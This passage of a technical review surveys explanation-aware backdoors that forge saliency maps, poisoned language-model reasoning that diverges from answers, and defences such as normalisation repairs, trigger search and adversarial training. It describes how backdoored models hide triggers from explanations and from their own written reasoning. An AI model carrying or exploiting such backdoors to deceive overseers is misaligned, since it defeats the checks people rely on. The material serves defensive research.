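Corallo and colleagues define the attack success rate to exclude inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but their figures appear to include them. For a target product of 0, their breakdown includes 1,033 inputs where the known number is 0, so the product is 0 without any attack. Similarly, one type of trigger had no effect in the arithmetic tasks but still scored about 10% for a target sum of 9, which is how often 9 is the correct sum. Some of the remaining 10% in the table therefore consists of correct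 answers.

The rules gave the least protection in the driving task, which is the closest to a real use. They completely blocked the order to drive forward and stop at the same time, but an attacker who wants to cause a crash would choose "forward", which succeeded as often with the rules as without them.

Rules also did little to stop attacks that aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. With the patch trigger, these attacks succeeded on 92.6% of additions with rules and 98.4% without, and on 95.7% of driving scenes with rules and 94.6% without. In the addition task, the network learned to give sums that were one too high, which it could do just by reading each digit as the next one up. Multiplication was the exception, where rules lowered the success rate from 79.8% to 51.6%.

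The network learned the trigger in either case. Its features for triggered images formed a separate group even when the attacker had altered only 1% of the training data. In the multiplication task with a target of 24, only the digits 3, 4, 6 and 8 can give the target. A breakdown by known number implies that the network classified triggered images as a 4 about 37% of the time, as a 6 about 33%, and as a 3 or an 8 about 14% each.

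Reachability also depends on the assumption that a trigger always produces the same concept. Noppel and colleagues planted four triggers in one network, so an attacker might plant one for each digit. If the attacker also knew $c$, they could produce a sum of 13 whenever $c$ is 4 or more, which is 60% of the time instead of 10%, but a product of 13 would remain impossible. Corallo and colleagues did not test this attack.

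### Whether a reader of the concepts could notice

If the rules are correct and the answer is wrong, at least one concept must be wrong. A person who sees a picture of a 5 and reads "7" in the list of concepts can spot the error immediately. In the driving task, someone who compared the 21 facts with the scene could find the false one. A forged saliency map is harder to check because the analyst has no correct map to compare it with.

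But the reader also has to look at the input. The conclusion is consistent with the concepts, so someone who checked only the derivation would find nothing wrong. Corallo and colleagues did not test human readers, and nobody in a moving car would have time to check.

A false concept is also weak evidence of a backdoor. DeepProbLog learns only from final answers, not from concept labels, and such a system can learn the wrong meanings for concepts even without an attack. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Concept labels would help prevent it, but Corallo and colleagues point out that an attacker who could also poison those labels might satisfy the rules with false but consistent concepts.

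### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and readers treat this text as an explanation. Like the list of concepts, the reasoning comes before the answer, but no fixed rule derives the answer from it, so the answer can contradict the reasoning.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, made a language model's written reasoning disagree with its answers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on some examples that kept the original question and answer but had reasoning that drifted to a different problem. In the strongest version, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75% of 400 tests, while only 14% of the final answers were about a wrong problem. In one case, the model was asked for the last three digits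 of 59! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 59). Its reasoning moved on to products of other number sequences, but its answer was about 59! again.

The model answered 68% of the questions correctly. With the smallest amount of poisoned data, which never diverted the reasoning, it answered 73% correctly. Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to have had little influence on its answers.

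This result comes partly from the set-up. The poisoned examples paired irrelevant reasoning with clean answers, which teaches a model to ignore its own reasoning. For many of the test numbers, the original problem and its replacement also have the same answer, 0, so a correct answer does not always mean that the model ignored the diversion. However, the gap was similar on two sets of programming problems, where the attack diverted the reasoning in 41.25% and 35.75% of tests and the answer in 9.25% and 8.25%.

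A reader could notice that the text had changed the subject, but software didn't detect this reliably. When Foerster and colleagues asked another language model to flag inconsistent training examples, it flagged 43.9% of the harmless examples and 63.8% of one set of poisoned examples.

The trigger in this experiment was the problem itself, so the reasoning had no separate trigger to mention or hide. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, studied whether explanations mention a separate trigger, using language models that answered without reasoning first. They planted ordinary backdoors, some of which made a model label a negative film review as positive, and then asked the model to explain the label.

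In about 17% of cases with a trigger, the explanation named the trigger as the cause. One stated that a review was positive because it contained "##", supposedly a positive word. Most of the other explanations gave a different reason, such as that a "bleak" and "desperate" film must be thought-provoking, or no meaningful reason.

The explanations were worse when the trigger was present. GPT-4o rated the clarity of explanations at 2.16 out of 5 for film reviews with a one-word trigger, compared with 4.07 for clean reviews. Ge and colleagues suggest that such a drop could help detect a backdoor. But a model may also explain a wrong label poorly when no trigger caused the error. These were also ordinary backdoors, so the results do not show how hard a disguised one would be to detect.

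Asking a model directly about its backdoor is no more reliable. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) found that one form of additional fine-tuning was not enough to enable a poisoned model to name its trigger when the trigger was absent from the prompt.

Even when written reasoning influences a model's answer, the model's later explanation may not mention it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers. The researchers then asked the models in 30,000 cases why their answers had left out an expected item. As the title indicates, the explanations tended not to name the inserted sentences as the cause. These models had no backdoor, but the finding suggests that an explanation given after the answer is a poor check on the reasoning before it.

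### What the design secures

An auditor can recalculate the answer of a prototype network or a neuro-symbolic classifier from its stated reasons. The model therefore can't use one set of reasons and report another, which is how most attacks on saliency maps work. Fixed rules also let a defender work out before training which answers no trigger could produce, whereas written reasoning provides neither guarantee.

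An attacker can still target the step from the input to the reasons, because a deep network still performs it. Checking that step requires someone who can recognise the concepts in the input without the model's help. Almost anyone can do this with digits or traffic scenes, but it is much harder with skin lesions, where the analyst may be relying on the model to recognise those concepts.

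## Defences that repair a suspect model

A buyer who distrusts a model can alter it in a way that should disable a backdoor, without first checking whether it has one. Noppel recommends this precaution whenever the integrity of a model or its training is in doubt. As of April 2026, he knew of only one repair designed for explanation-aware backdoors, which Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag presented in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. The alternative is a general method for removing backdoors. Those discussed below do not use explanations, so a forged saliency map cannot affect them.

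### The learned parameters of batch normalisation

The repair replaces batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks apply after each convolution. Batch normalisation keeps the values in each channel (the activation map of one filter) within a similar range. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Once the network is in use, it relies on running averages from training:

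$$\text{output} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $z$ is an activation, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance of its channel, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each channel, which can strengthen the channel or nearly silence it. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the softplus parameter.)

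Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with the originals, layer by layer, to see which weights an attack changes. In networks with ordinary batch normalisation, all layers changed slightly, including the normalisation layers. When they removed batch normalisation before the attack, the convolution weights changed far more. When they kept the layers but did not train $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the change was in between. They conclude that changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ achieve part of the attack's effect, so the other weights change less. In one example, the attacker's target picture appeared in the activations of the last convolutional layer and disappeared when they replaced the normalisation.

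### Normalising each channel from the current batch

The replacement, called channel-wise feature normalisation, drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and ignores the stored averages. It computes the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of each channel $c$ from the images that the network is processing at that moment:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{MHW}\sum_{m,i,j} X_c[m,i,j], \qquad \hat X_c = \frac{X_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}$$

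$X_c$ holds the channel's activations for $M$ images, each on a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions. The replacement needs no further training and no clean data.

Suppose an attack has given one channel a scale of 2 and a shift of −1, and the stored mean and variance are both 1. To keep the numbers small, let each image produce a single activation in this channel, 1 without the trigger and 6 with it. Batch normalisation turns these values into

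$$\text{clean: } 2 \cdot \frac{1-1}{1} - 1 = -1 \qquad\qquad \text{triggered: } 2 \cdot \frac{6-1}{1} - 1 = 9$$

A batch of four clean images and one triggered image has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Channel-wise feature normalisation therefore gives

$$\text{clean: } \frac{1-2}{2} = -0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{triggered: } \frac{6-2}{2} = 2$$

The trigger's signal falls from 9 to 2. If all five images contained the trigger, the mean would be 6 and the signal would vanish. The strength of the repair may therefore depend on the share of images in a batch that contain the trigger. Kadir and colleagues varied the batch size but report no test that varied this share.

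### Results on photographs and traffic signs

Kadir and colleagues reproduced the three attacks of Noppel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, then replaced the normalisation. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for networks the attacker trained with mean squared error. The distance is between the map for the triggered image and the original network's map.

| Attack | Explanation method | Attack success rate | Accuracy with trigger | Distance from original map |
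|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | Input gradient | – | 82% → 73% | 0.13 → 0.03 |
| Simple fooling | Grad-CAM | – | 89% → 85% | 0.33 → 0.05 |
| Simple fooling | Relevance-CAM | – | 89% → 86% | 0.28 → 0.02 |
| Red herring | Input gradient | 100% → 4% | 10% → 75% | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| Red herring | Grad-CAM | 100% → 1% | 10% → 84% | 0.35 → 0.04 |
| Red herring | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 10% → 85% | 0.30 → 0.02 |
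| Full disguise | Input gradient | 100% → 3% | 10% → 41% | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Full disguise | Grad-CAM | 100% → 0% | 10% → 83% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Full disguise | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 10% → 89% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The paper's abstract reports about 99% lower attack success and 91% lower explanation error across the three attacks. The 99% figure fits the results for networks attacked through Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, but for the input gradient, up to 10% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker had trained with structural dissimilarity. The 91% figure can only apply to simple fooling and red herrings, because under full disguise the explanation map was already close to the original, and the table shows that the repair moves it slightly further away.

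The restored maps also score less well on structural dissimilarity. For red herrings, the distance fell from 0.56 to 0.14 with Grad-CAM, but only from 0.50 to 0.40 with the input gradient. On clean images, the repair increased the distance between that network's gradient maps and the originals from 0.22 to 0.40.

A repaired network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify many triggered images. In the worst CIFAR-10 case, the repaired network assigned only 3% of triggered images to the attacker's class but classified 41% correctly, which would still suit an attacker who wanted any error. Against simple fooling, where most predictions were already correct, the repair lowered accuracy on triggered images by 3 to 14 percentage points. These networks still classified 91% of clean images correctly after the repair. The tables for red herrings and full disguise give no accuracy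 on clean images.

On the traffic signs, the repair stopped every red herring and full disguise attack that targeted Grad-CAM or Relevance-CAM, and accuracy with the trigger was at least 94%. The repair again worked less well for the input gradient, where full disguise still succeeded on 57% of signs and accuracy with the trigger was 25%. In the simple fooling test, the repair reduced accuracy on triggered signs from 80% to 10%, so it damaged the predictions far more than the attack did. The red herring result for the input gradient looks much better, with 95% accuracy and no successful attacks, but that network's figures before the repair match those for Grad-CAM in every column, which may be a copying error.

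Kadir and colleagues attribute the weak results to the instability of gradient explanations. That could explain noisy maps, but not wrong predictions, which do not depend on the explanation method. An attacker may have to change the convolution weights more to forge a gradient map, and the repair does not change those weights.

### Dependence on the rest of the batch

With this repair, the network's answer for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Kadir and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on a network backdoored with a red herring attack against Relevance-CAM. Attack success was negligible even with a single image, probably because one image still supplies many positions per channel. Accuracy was adequate only with more than five images, which is inconvenient for a clinic that receives one X-ray at a time.

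An attacker might also exploit this dependence. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack on models that similarly compute their normalisation from the current batch. The attacker alters some images in the batch to change the shared mean and variance, which pushes a different image towards the attacker's class. The paper does not test channel-wise feature normalisation. A defender could fill each batch with trusted images, but the repair would then need clean data after all. Each batch would also usually contain a single triggered image among clean ones, and in the invented example above, the repair left some of the signal in that case.

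### Attackers who avoid or expect the repair

Kadir and colleagues also attacked networks that had no batch normalisation, and every red herring and full disguise attack succeeded on all triggered images. For networks with normalisation layers but no learned scale and shift, the success rate was between 86% and 100%. The researchers leave the defence of networks without batch normalisation to future work. Clients can insist on batch normalisation if they specify the architecture, but not if they download a finished model.

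These results also make it less clear why the repair works. An attack can succeed without $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the repair both drops these parameters and changes the stored mean and variance. Testing each change separately would show which one matters.

The closest thing to a test of an adaptive attacker is in the supplement. One attacker left batch normalisation unchanged and altered only the network's other weights. Another fine-tuned the network with channel-wise feature normalisation already in place. The table gives accuracy on clean images, averaged over nine networks for each attacker. The original networks scored 91.3%.

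| Attacker | With batch normalisation | With channel-wise feature normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the other weights | 11.5% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tunes with the replacement in place | 12.5% | 47.4% |

Kadir and colleagues conclude that such attacks are not viable, because a buyer would notice the drop in accuracy. That drop is weak evidence, because the attacker's loss function in Noppel and colleagues' work also penalises errors on clean images. Accuracy close to guessing therefore suggests that the fine-tuning went wrong, and doesn't show that a better attempt would fail. The supplement also omits the most important attacker, one who trains the network to behave normally before the replacement and to keep its backdoor afterwards. Noppel considers it an open question whether the repair would still work against an attacker who anticipates it.

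### Searching for the trigger and pruning neurons

General methods for removing backdoors often assume that a few neurons respond to the trigger and do little else. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, then trains the remaining network on clean data to restore its accuracy. In most cases, this completely disabled ordinary backdoors with a fixed target class, even when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

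Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor's trigger by finding, for each class, the smallest change to the input that makes the network choose that class (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026). Suppose that nine classes each require a patch of 50 to 70 pixels but "automobile" requires only 16 (invented numbers). Neural Cleanse would flag "automobile" as the likely target of a backdoor.

Neural Cleanse missed the simple fooling attacks of Fang and Choromanska, whose triggers do not change the predicted class. They also tried fine-pruning, but targeted attacks kept producing false explanation maps until the pruning noticeably reduced accuracy. Some untargeted attacks became more successful as more neurons were pruned.

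The fine-pruning test was incomplete. Fang and Choromanska pruned only the last hidden layer and describe no training on clean data afterwards, which is half of the method. One of their three explanation methods, VisualBackProp, does not use the last hidden layer, so pruning it could hardly have corrected those maps. They also tested activation clustering, which tries to separate clean and triggered inputs by their activations. It failed in most cases, and a buyer could rarely use it because it requires the infected training data.

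Red herrings and full disguise should be easier to detect, because their triggers change the prediction. Noppel and colleagues used a 16-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse should be able to find a patch that small whatever the saliency map shows. Triggers that spread over the whole image would be much harder to find. Noppel strongly expects existing detection methods to carry over to explanation-aware backdoors, but knows of no thorough study. He is less confident about fine-pruning, since nobody has established that these backdoors concentrate in a few neurons. Kadir and colleagues found small changes in every layer, which is a further reason for doubt.

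A removal that counts as successful might still be incomplete, because general methods measure success by the model's predictions. After the repair, the trigger of a red herring attack could stop changing the predicted class but still change the explanation map, which would make the attack a case of simple fooling.

### Recent successors

In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that Neural Cleanse tends to fail against triggers that vary from image to image, and that fine-pruning greatly reduces accuracy when clean data are scarce. To make the backdoor more conspicuous, they train a copy of the network to misclassify a few clean images, which suppresses its normal behaviour but leaves the backdoor largely intact. Existing detection and removal methods then work on this exposed network. They tested the approach on ten image attacks and six text attacks.

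Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, search for the trigger's effect inside the network instead of the trigger itself. The last layer computes the class scores from a list of features. For each class $k$, they calculate the smallest shift $s$ of these features that would move every clean image into that class:

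$$s_k^* = \arg\min_{s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat x_i + s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j \ne k$$

Here $\hat x_i$ contains the features of image $i$, and $w_j$ the last layer's weights for class $j$. An unusually small shift marks $k$ as the attacker's class. The researchers then train the network to give each image its correct class even after they add the shift to its features.

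In principle, this approach works against full disguise, because the last layer receives only the features. A trigger has to shift those features to change the class, however well the attacker forges the map. But an adaptive attacker could try to make the shift look ordinary, and Iwahana and colleagues note that some existing backdoors are already designed to hide in the feature space. The method would probably find nothing against simple fooling, because no trigger moves images into another class.

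### Clean data and lost accuracy

All the general methods need data the defender can trust. The table separates effects that researchers have tested on explanation-aware backdoors from effects that are only expected.

| Method | Trusted clean data | Tested on explanation-aware backdoors | Only expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-wise feature normalisation | None, but preferably more than five inputs at a time | All three attacks: mostly effective, except for the input gradient | Uncertain against an adaptive attacker |
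| Neural Cleanse | Often 5% of the training set | Simple fooling: no network flagged | Should find small patches in red herrings and full disguise |
| Fine-pruning | Often 1% to 5% | Simple fooling, pruning step only: not effective | Uncertain for red herrings and full disguise |
| Exposing the backdoor first | About 1% | No | May help against red herrings and full disguise |
| Reconstructing the feature shift | A small set from the same source as the training data | No | Should detect red herrings and full disguise, but not simple fooling |

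In experiments on models that process both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) allowed 1,000 clean samples for fine-pruning. A client who outsourced the training may have enough clean data, but someone who downloaded the model may have to collect and check it first.

The amount of clean data affects how much a repair reduces a model's accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied removal methods to networks with practically no poisoned training data, so that any loss came from the method, not the backdoor. Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. In a separate comparison of eight methods, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy by only 0.13 points, while I-BAU reduced it by 5.70. A buyer who repairs every suspect model as a precaution therefore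 loses some accuracy even when the model has no backdoor.

Published results can understate how much accuracy a model loses when it is repaired. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench, a benchmark for these methods, trained the networks for three of its sixteen attacks without ever lowering the learning rate. Those networks had low accuracy before repair, so fine-tuning appeared to improve them.

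Xu and colleagues also found that the same repair can work in one set-up and fail in another. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch backdoor to 1.5% in BackdoorBench's set-up, but only to 37% in their own, which used a similar network and half the proportion of poisoned images. They could measure these rates because they knew the trigger, so a buyer who does not know it cannot tell whether the repair has worked.

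## Defences that make explanations harder to forge

Because a buyer often cannot check whether a repair has worked, some defences protect the explanation instead. If an attacker cannot control the saliency map, a trigger that changes the prediction should show up in it. Researchers have tried combining several explanation methods, adding noise, and training networks to withstand altered inputs. Others have tried to prove a limit on how much an explanation can change.

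### Combining several explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, proposed averaging the maps of several methods, after rescaling each map so that its scores add up to 1. They assume that a true explanation $\hat E$ exists. If $E_j$ is the map from method $j$ and $\bar E$ is the average of $J$ maps, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat E\|^2 = \|\bar E - \hat E\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar E\|^2$$

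The left side is the typical error of a single method. It equals the error of the average plus the spread of the maps, so the average is never worse than a typical method. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.5 and three methods give it 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their mean squared error is 0.07, but the average score of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01. The advantage comes entirely from disagreement between the methods. If an attacker makes all three give 0.9, the spread is zero and the average is as wrong as each map.

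Rieger and Hansen tested the idea on 100 ImageNet photographs with a VGG16 network. The attacker could alter the photograph but not the network, and knew which methods were averaged. These were the input gradient, relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. For comparison, they also attacked integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table shows how much closer each attack brought the map to the attacker's target.

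| Explanation | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The averaged explanation was harder to forge, but the attacker could still change it substantially. By mean squared error, it was barely more robust than the input gradient alone. The attack on the average also altered the photographs less than any other attack did. Rieger and Hansen take this as a further sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the attack stopped too early.

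They excluded attackers who change the network and wrote that the attack by Heo and colleagues had carried over to every method considered. But in Heo and colleagues' results, the deception sometimes hardly carried over.

Noppel and colleagues measured the same kind of transfer for explanation-aware backdoors. They suggest requiring several explanation methods to agree, so that a disagreement would warn the defender instead of being averaged out. To test whether a backdoor would cause such a disagreement, they applied other methods to networks in which a trigger makes one method show a square. The table gives the mean squared error between each map and the square. Two unrelated maps would have an error of about 2.

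| Method the attacker trained on | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

A backdoor trained on the input gradient barely affected Grad-CAM or Relevance-CAM, and backdoors trained on those two methods did not fool the input gradient. Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM are less independent of each other. When the attacker trained on Grad-CAM alone, the Relevance-CAM map still had a correlation of about 0.83 with the square. Both methods add up the activation maps of a convolutional layer, so a defender gains little by checking one against the other.

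In the last row, the attacker trained on all three methods at once. The objective is the earlier one with a weighted sum of distances in place of a single distance:

$$\sum_{h \in H} w_h\, d\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x^{(h)}\big), \qquad \sum_{h \in H} w_h = 1$$

$H$ is the set of methods under attack, and each method can have its own target map $r_x^{(h)}$. This network fooled all three methods, but the input gradient least well. The structural dissimilarity from the square was 0.147 for the input gradient and 0.029 for the other two methods.

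Full disguise against all three methods also changed the prediction on every triggered image. The distances from the original maps were 0.139 for the input gradient, 0.073 for Grad-CAM and 0.756 for Relevance-CAM. The figures for the input gradient and Relevance-CAM are probably swapped, because the input gradient was usually the hardest method to control. If so, the disguise worked about as well as it did against each method separately.

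Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can never know which explanation method the defender will use, and that training on all of them probably takes too much computation. Researchers have proposed at least 150 methods, and a defender could choose several at random. But an attacker may need to cover only the popular ones, and an attack trained on one method partly works on related methods.

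The bigger difficulty is that explanation methods also disagree about clean networks and ordinary backdoors. In the VGG16 tests by Lin and colleagues, LIME located triggers far more reliably than Grad-CAM, although the triggers had not been disguised. A defender would need to know how much disagreement is normal for a given network. Noppel and colleagues measured how well the deception transfers from one explanation method to another, but did not build a detector or count its false alarms.

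### Adding noise

Random noise might destroy a trigger before the network can respond to it. Noppel and colleagues tested this on a red herring attack by adding Gaussian noise to the input images. Clean accuracy began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate stayed high until about 2.5. The forged maps also persisted until the noise was strong.

A defender can instead add noise only when computing the explanation. SmoothGrad computes it from noisy copies of the image, 50 in this experiment, so it takes about 50 times as long as a single gradient. Against a red herring trained on the plain gradient, SmoothGrad increased the explanation's distance from the attacker's map by 0.112, which corresponds to a drop in correlation of only about 0.06.

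Even this small benefit disappeared when the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training objective. The table compares this adaptive attacker with the earlier one, who trained on the plain gradient. The distances are mean squared errors from the map the attacker wanted, and the last two columns describe the adaptive attack.

| Attack | Distance, plain gradient | Distance, SmoothGrad | Clean accuracy | Result with the trigger |
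|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | 0.120 | 0.011 | 89.7% | 89.7% accuracy |
| Red herring | 0.031 | 0.011 | 90.0% | 100% attack success |
| Full disguise | 0.612 | 0.166 | 89.2% | 100% attack success |

If Noppel and colleagues scaled both kinds of map in the same way, the smoothed explanation was easier to forge than the plain one. This could be because averaging removes many of the isolated bright points that make gradient maps hard to control. The attack lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points from the original network's 91.9%.

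Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad much harder to fool, but their photographs were larger and their attack had to falsify the explanation map for every one. A backdoor has to falsify the map only when the trigger is present.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training is the standard protection against images that someone has faintly altered to cause a wrong prediction. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly:

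$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner step looks for the alteration $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to limit that damage. The alteration may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested whether this also protects explanations. They compared three standard methods (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), which only consider predictions, with extended versions that also consider the explanation. The extension of PGD-AT, for example, adds the term

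$$\lambda_e\, d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta'$ are the weights before the defence. The term penalises the network if its map for the altered image differs from the original network's map for the clean one. The comparison also included three existing methods for stabilising explanations. RAR penalises differences between the maps of clean and altered images. ATEX and CRC also train on altered images, but do not search for the most damaging alteration.

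All the experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 and Grad-CAM. The attacker knew each protected network and could retune the attack to it. In the table, a map counts as forged if it came close enough to a square, using a threshold that Hahnemann and colleagues derived from seven people's judgements. Where the table gives two figures for clean accuracy, the first is for a defender who trained against simple fooling and the second for one who trained against the red herring.

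| Training | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Simple fooling: forged maps | Red herring: forged maps | Red herring: correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 91.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0% |
| PGD-AT | 91 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 96 | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 31.5% |
| MART | 95 | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 38.0% |
| Extended PGD-AT | 607 | 71.0% / 77.8% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
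| Extended TRADES | 589 | 88.1% / 81.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 29.2% |
| Extended MART | 606 | 83.5% / 80.4% | 69.2% | 0% | 29.5% |
| RAR | 612 | 87.1% / 82.1% | 98.3% | 0% | 28.5% |
| ATEX | 757 | 87.8% | 30.8% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| CRC | 120 | 77.2% | 38.4% | 31.1% | 1.3% |

The standard methods almost completely stopped the forged maps, although their training did not use explanations. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, took 91 to 96 seconds, compared with around 600 for most of the methods designed for explanations. Only the extended version of TRADES matched the standard methods against both attacks. It also kept clean accuracy at 88.1% when trained against simple fooling. However, it barely protected predictions, and classified only 3.0% of images correctly under a red herring attack.

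The poor results of the other dedicated methods may partly reflect how Hahnemann and colleagues trained them. The extended PGD-AT failed against simple fooling when it was trained on that attack, but when it was trained on full disguise, none of the maps counted as forged. The researchers say that, for simple fooling, their search for good settings produced satisfying results only with TRADES. Better settings might therefore narrow the gap.

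All the methods made the network less accurate. Hahnemann and colleagues report losses of 5 to 22 percentage points, although the smallest losses in their results are about 4. The standard methods reduced accuracy by 12 to 17 points, far more than most of the repairs described earlier. They also changed the explanations of clean images, which had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 with the original maps.

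Protecting the map did not fully protect the prediction. In the red herring test, only about a third of the predictions stayed correct under the standard methods. With full disguise, the attacker could still cause many wrong predictions with normal-looking explanations, since the networks classified 31% to 38% of the altered images correctly and their maps barely changed.

The defender did not need to guess the attacker's target map. Networks trained against maps highlighting the left half of the image also resisted maps highlighting the right half, and vice versa.

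Hahnemann and colleagues write that it is unclear why standard training succeeds. They expect the results to hold for larger images and networks, but did not test this because their experiments already required about 16,320 GPU hours.

### What this leaves unknown about triggers

These attackers altered images but not the network. Noppel also presents adversarial training as a defence against altered inputs. In an explanation-aware backdoor, however, the attacker has already changed the weights, and the trigger is usually much more conspicuous than the training allows for. A white square with a black border can change a pixel by almost the full range of 255, whereas the training allows for a change of 8.

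A buyer could still apply adversarial training to a suspect model. This might weaken the backdoor as a side effect, or leave it intact because none of the training images contains the trigger. If the buyer's data include poisoned images, the training could even reinforce the backdoor. The extended methods use the suspect network's own maps as the standard, so if the training data include a triggered image, these methods would teach the network to keep the forged map.

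Adversarial training is more directly relevant to composite attacks, in which the attacker disguises an ordinary backdoor by faintly altering the rest of the image. If the training stopped that alteration from working, the explanation map might reveal the trigger. Hahnemann and colleagues did not test this combination or any explanation method other than Grad-CAM.

### What a robustness guarantee states

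Experiments can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A robustness guarantee covers every possible attack within a stated limit. A typical one has the form

$$d_X(x, \tilde x) \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_E\big(h(x),\, h(\tilde x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

This means that if an altered input $\tilde x$ is within a distance $\delta$ of the input $x$, the same model's explanations of the two inputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

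Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same terms for different guarantees. For example, one group uses "attributional robustness" to mean that an explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Two other groups use it for a fixed limit on the change in the explanation, which applies only to nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The first guarantee is stronger. If the multiple is 2 and inputs may change by up to 0.1, explanations can change by at most 0.2, and by proportionally less for smaller input changes. A fixed limit of 0.2 would allow the explanation to change by the full 0.2 even if the input changed by much less than 0.1.

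Definitions also differ because they are meant for different attackers. Limiting the guarantee to inputs of the same class makes sense against simple fooling, which leaves the class unchanged. The limit is also reasonable because the explanation for "cat" answers a different question from the explanation for "dog". But a red herring changes the class, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Dropping the class condition covers red herrings but helps an attacker who wants full disguise. That attacker changes the prediction and wants the explanation to stay the same, which the guarantee ensures. Noppel and Wressnegger consider requiring the explanation to change noticeably whenever the class changes. This would hinder full disguise but help an attacker who changes the prediction and wants any explanation other than the true one. They leave open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict.

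A guarantee for one input may not extend to all inputs. Each image can have a guarantee with its own $\delta$, even if no single useful value works for every image.

### Explanations with certificates

A certificate is a proof that a guarantee holds for a given model, usually around one input. Noppel and Wressnegger describe two approaches. The first applies to ReLU networks, which divide the space of inputs into regions where the output is a linear function of the input. The gradient is constant within each region, so the distance from an input to the edge of its region is how far the input can move without changing the gradient. The second adds random noise to the input and guarantees, with high probability, that the most important features will largely stay the same.

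*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) develops a certificate that can also cover small changes to the weights. The method replaces each input value or weight with an interval and calculates the range of every quantity in the network, first forwards to the output and then backwards to the gradient. This gives an upper and a lower limit for each feature's loss gradient, which is closely related to the input gradient.

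Take a model with one input and two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, and for simplicity use the gradient of its output. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the gradient is 6. If each weight may change by up to 2.5%, then

$$1.95 \times 2.925 \approx 5.70 \ \le\ w_1 w_2\ \le\ 2.05 \times 3.075 \approx 6.30$$

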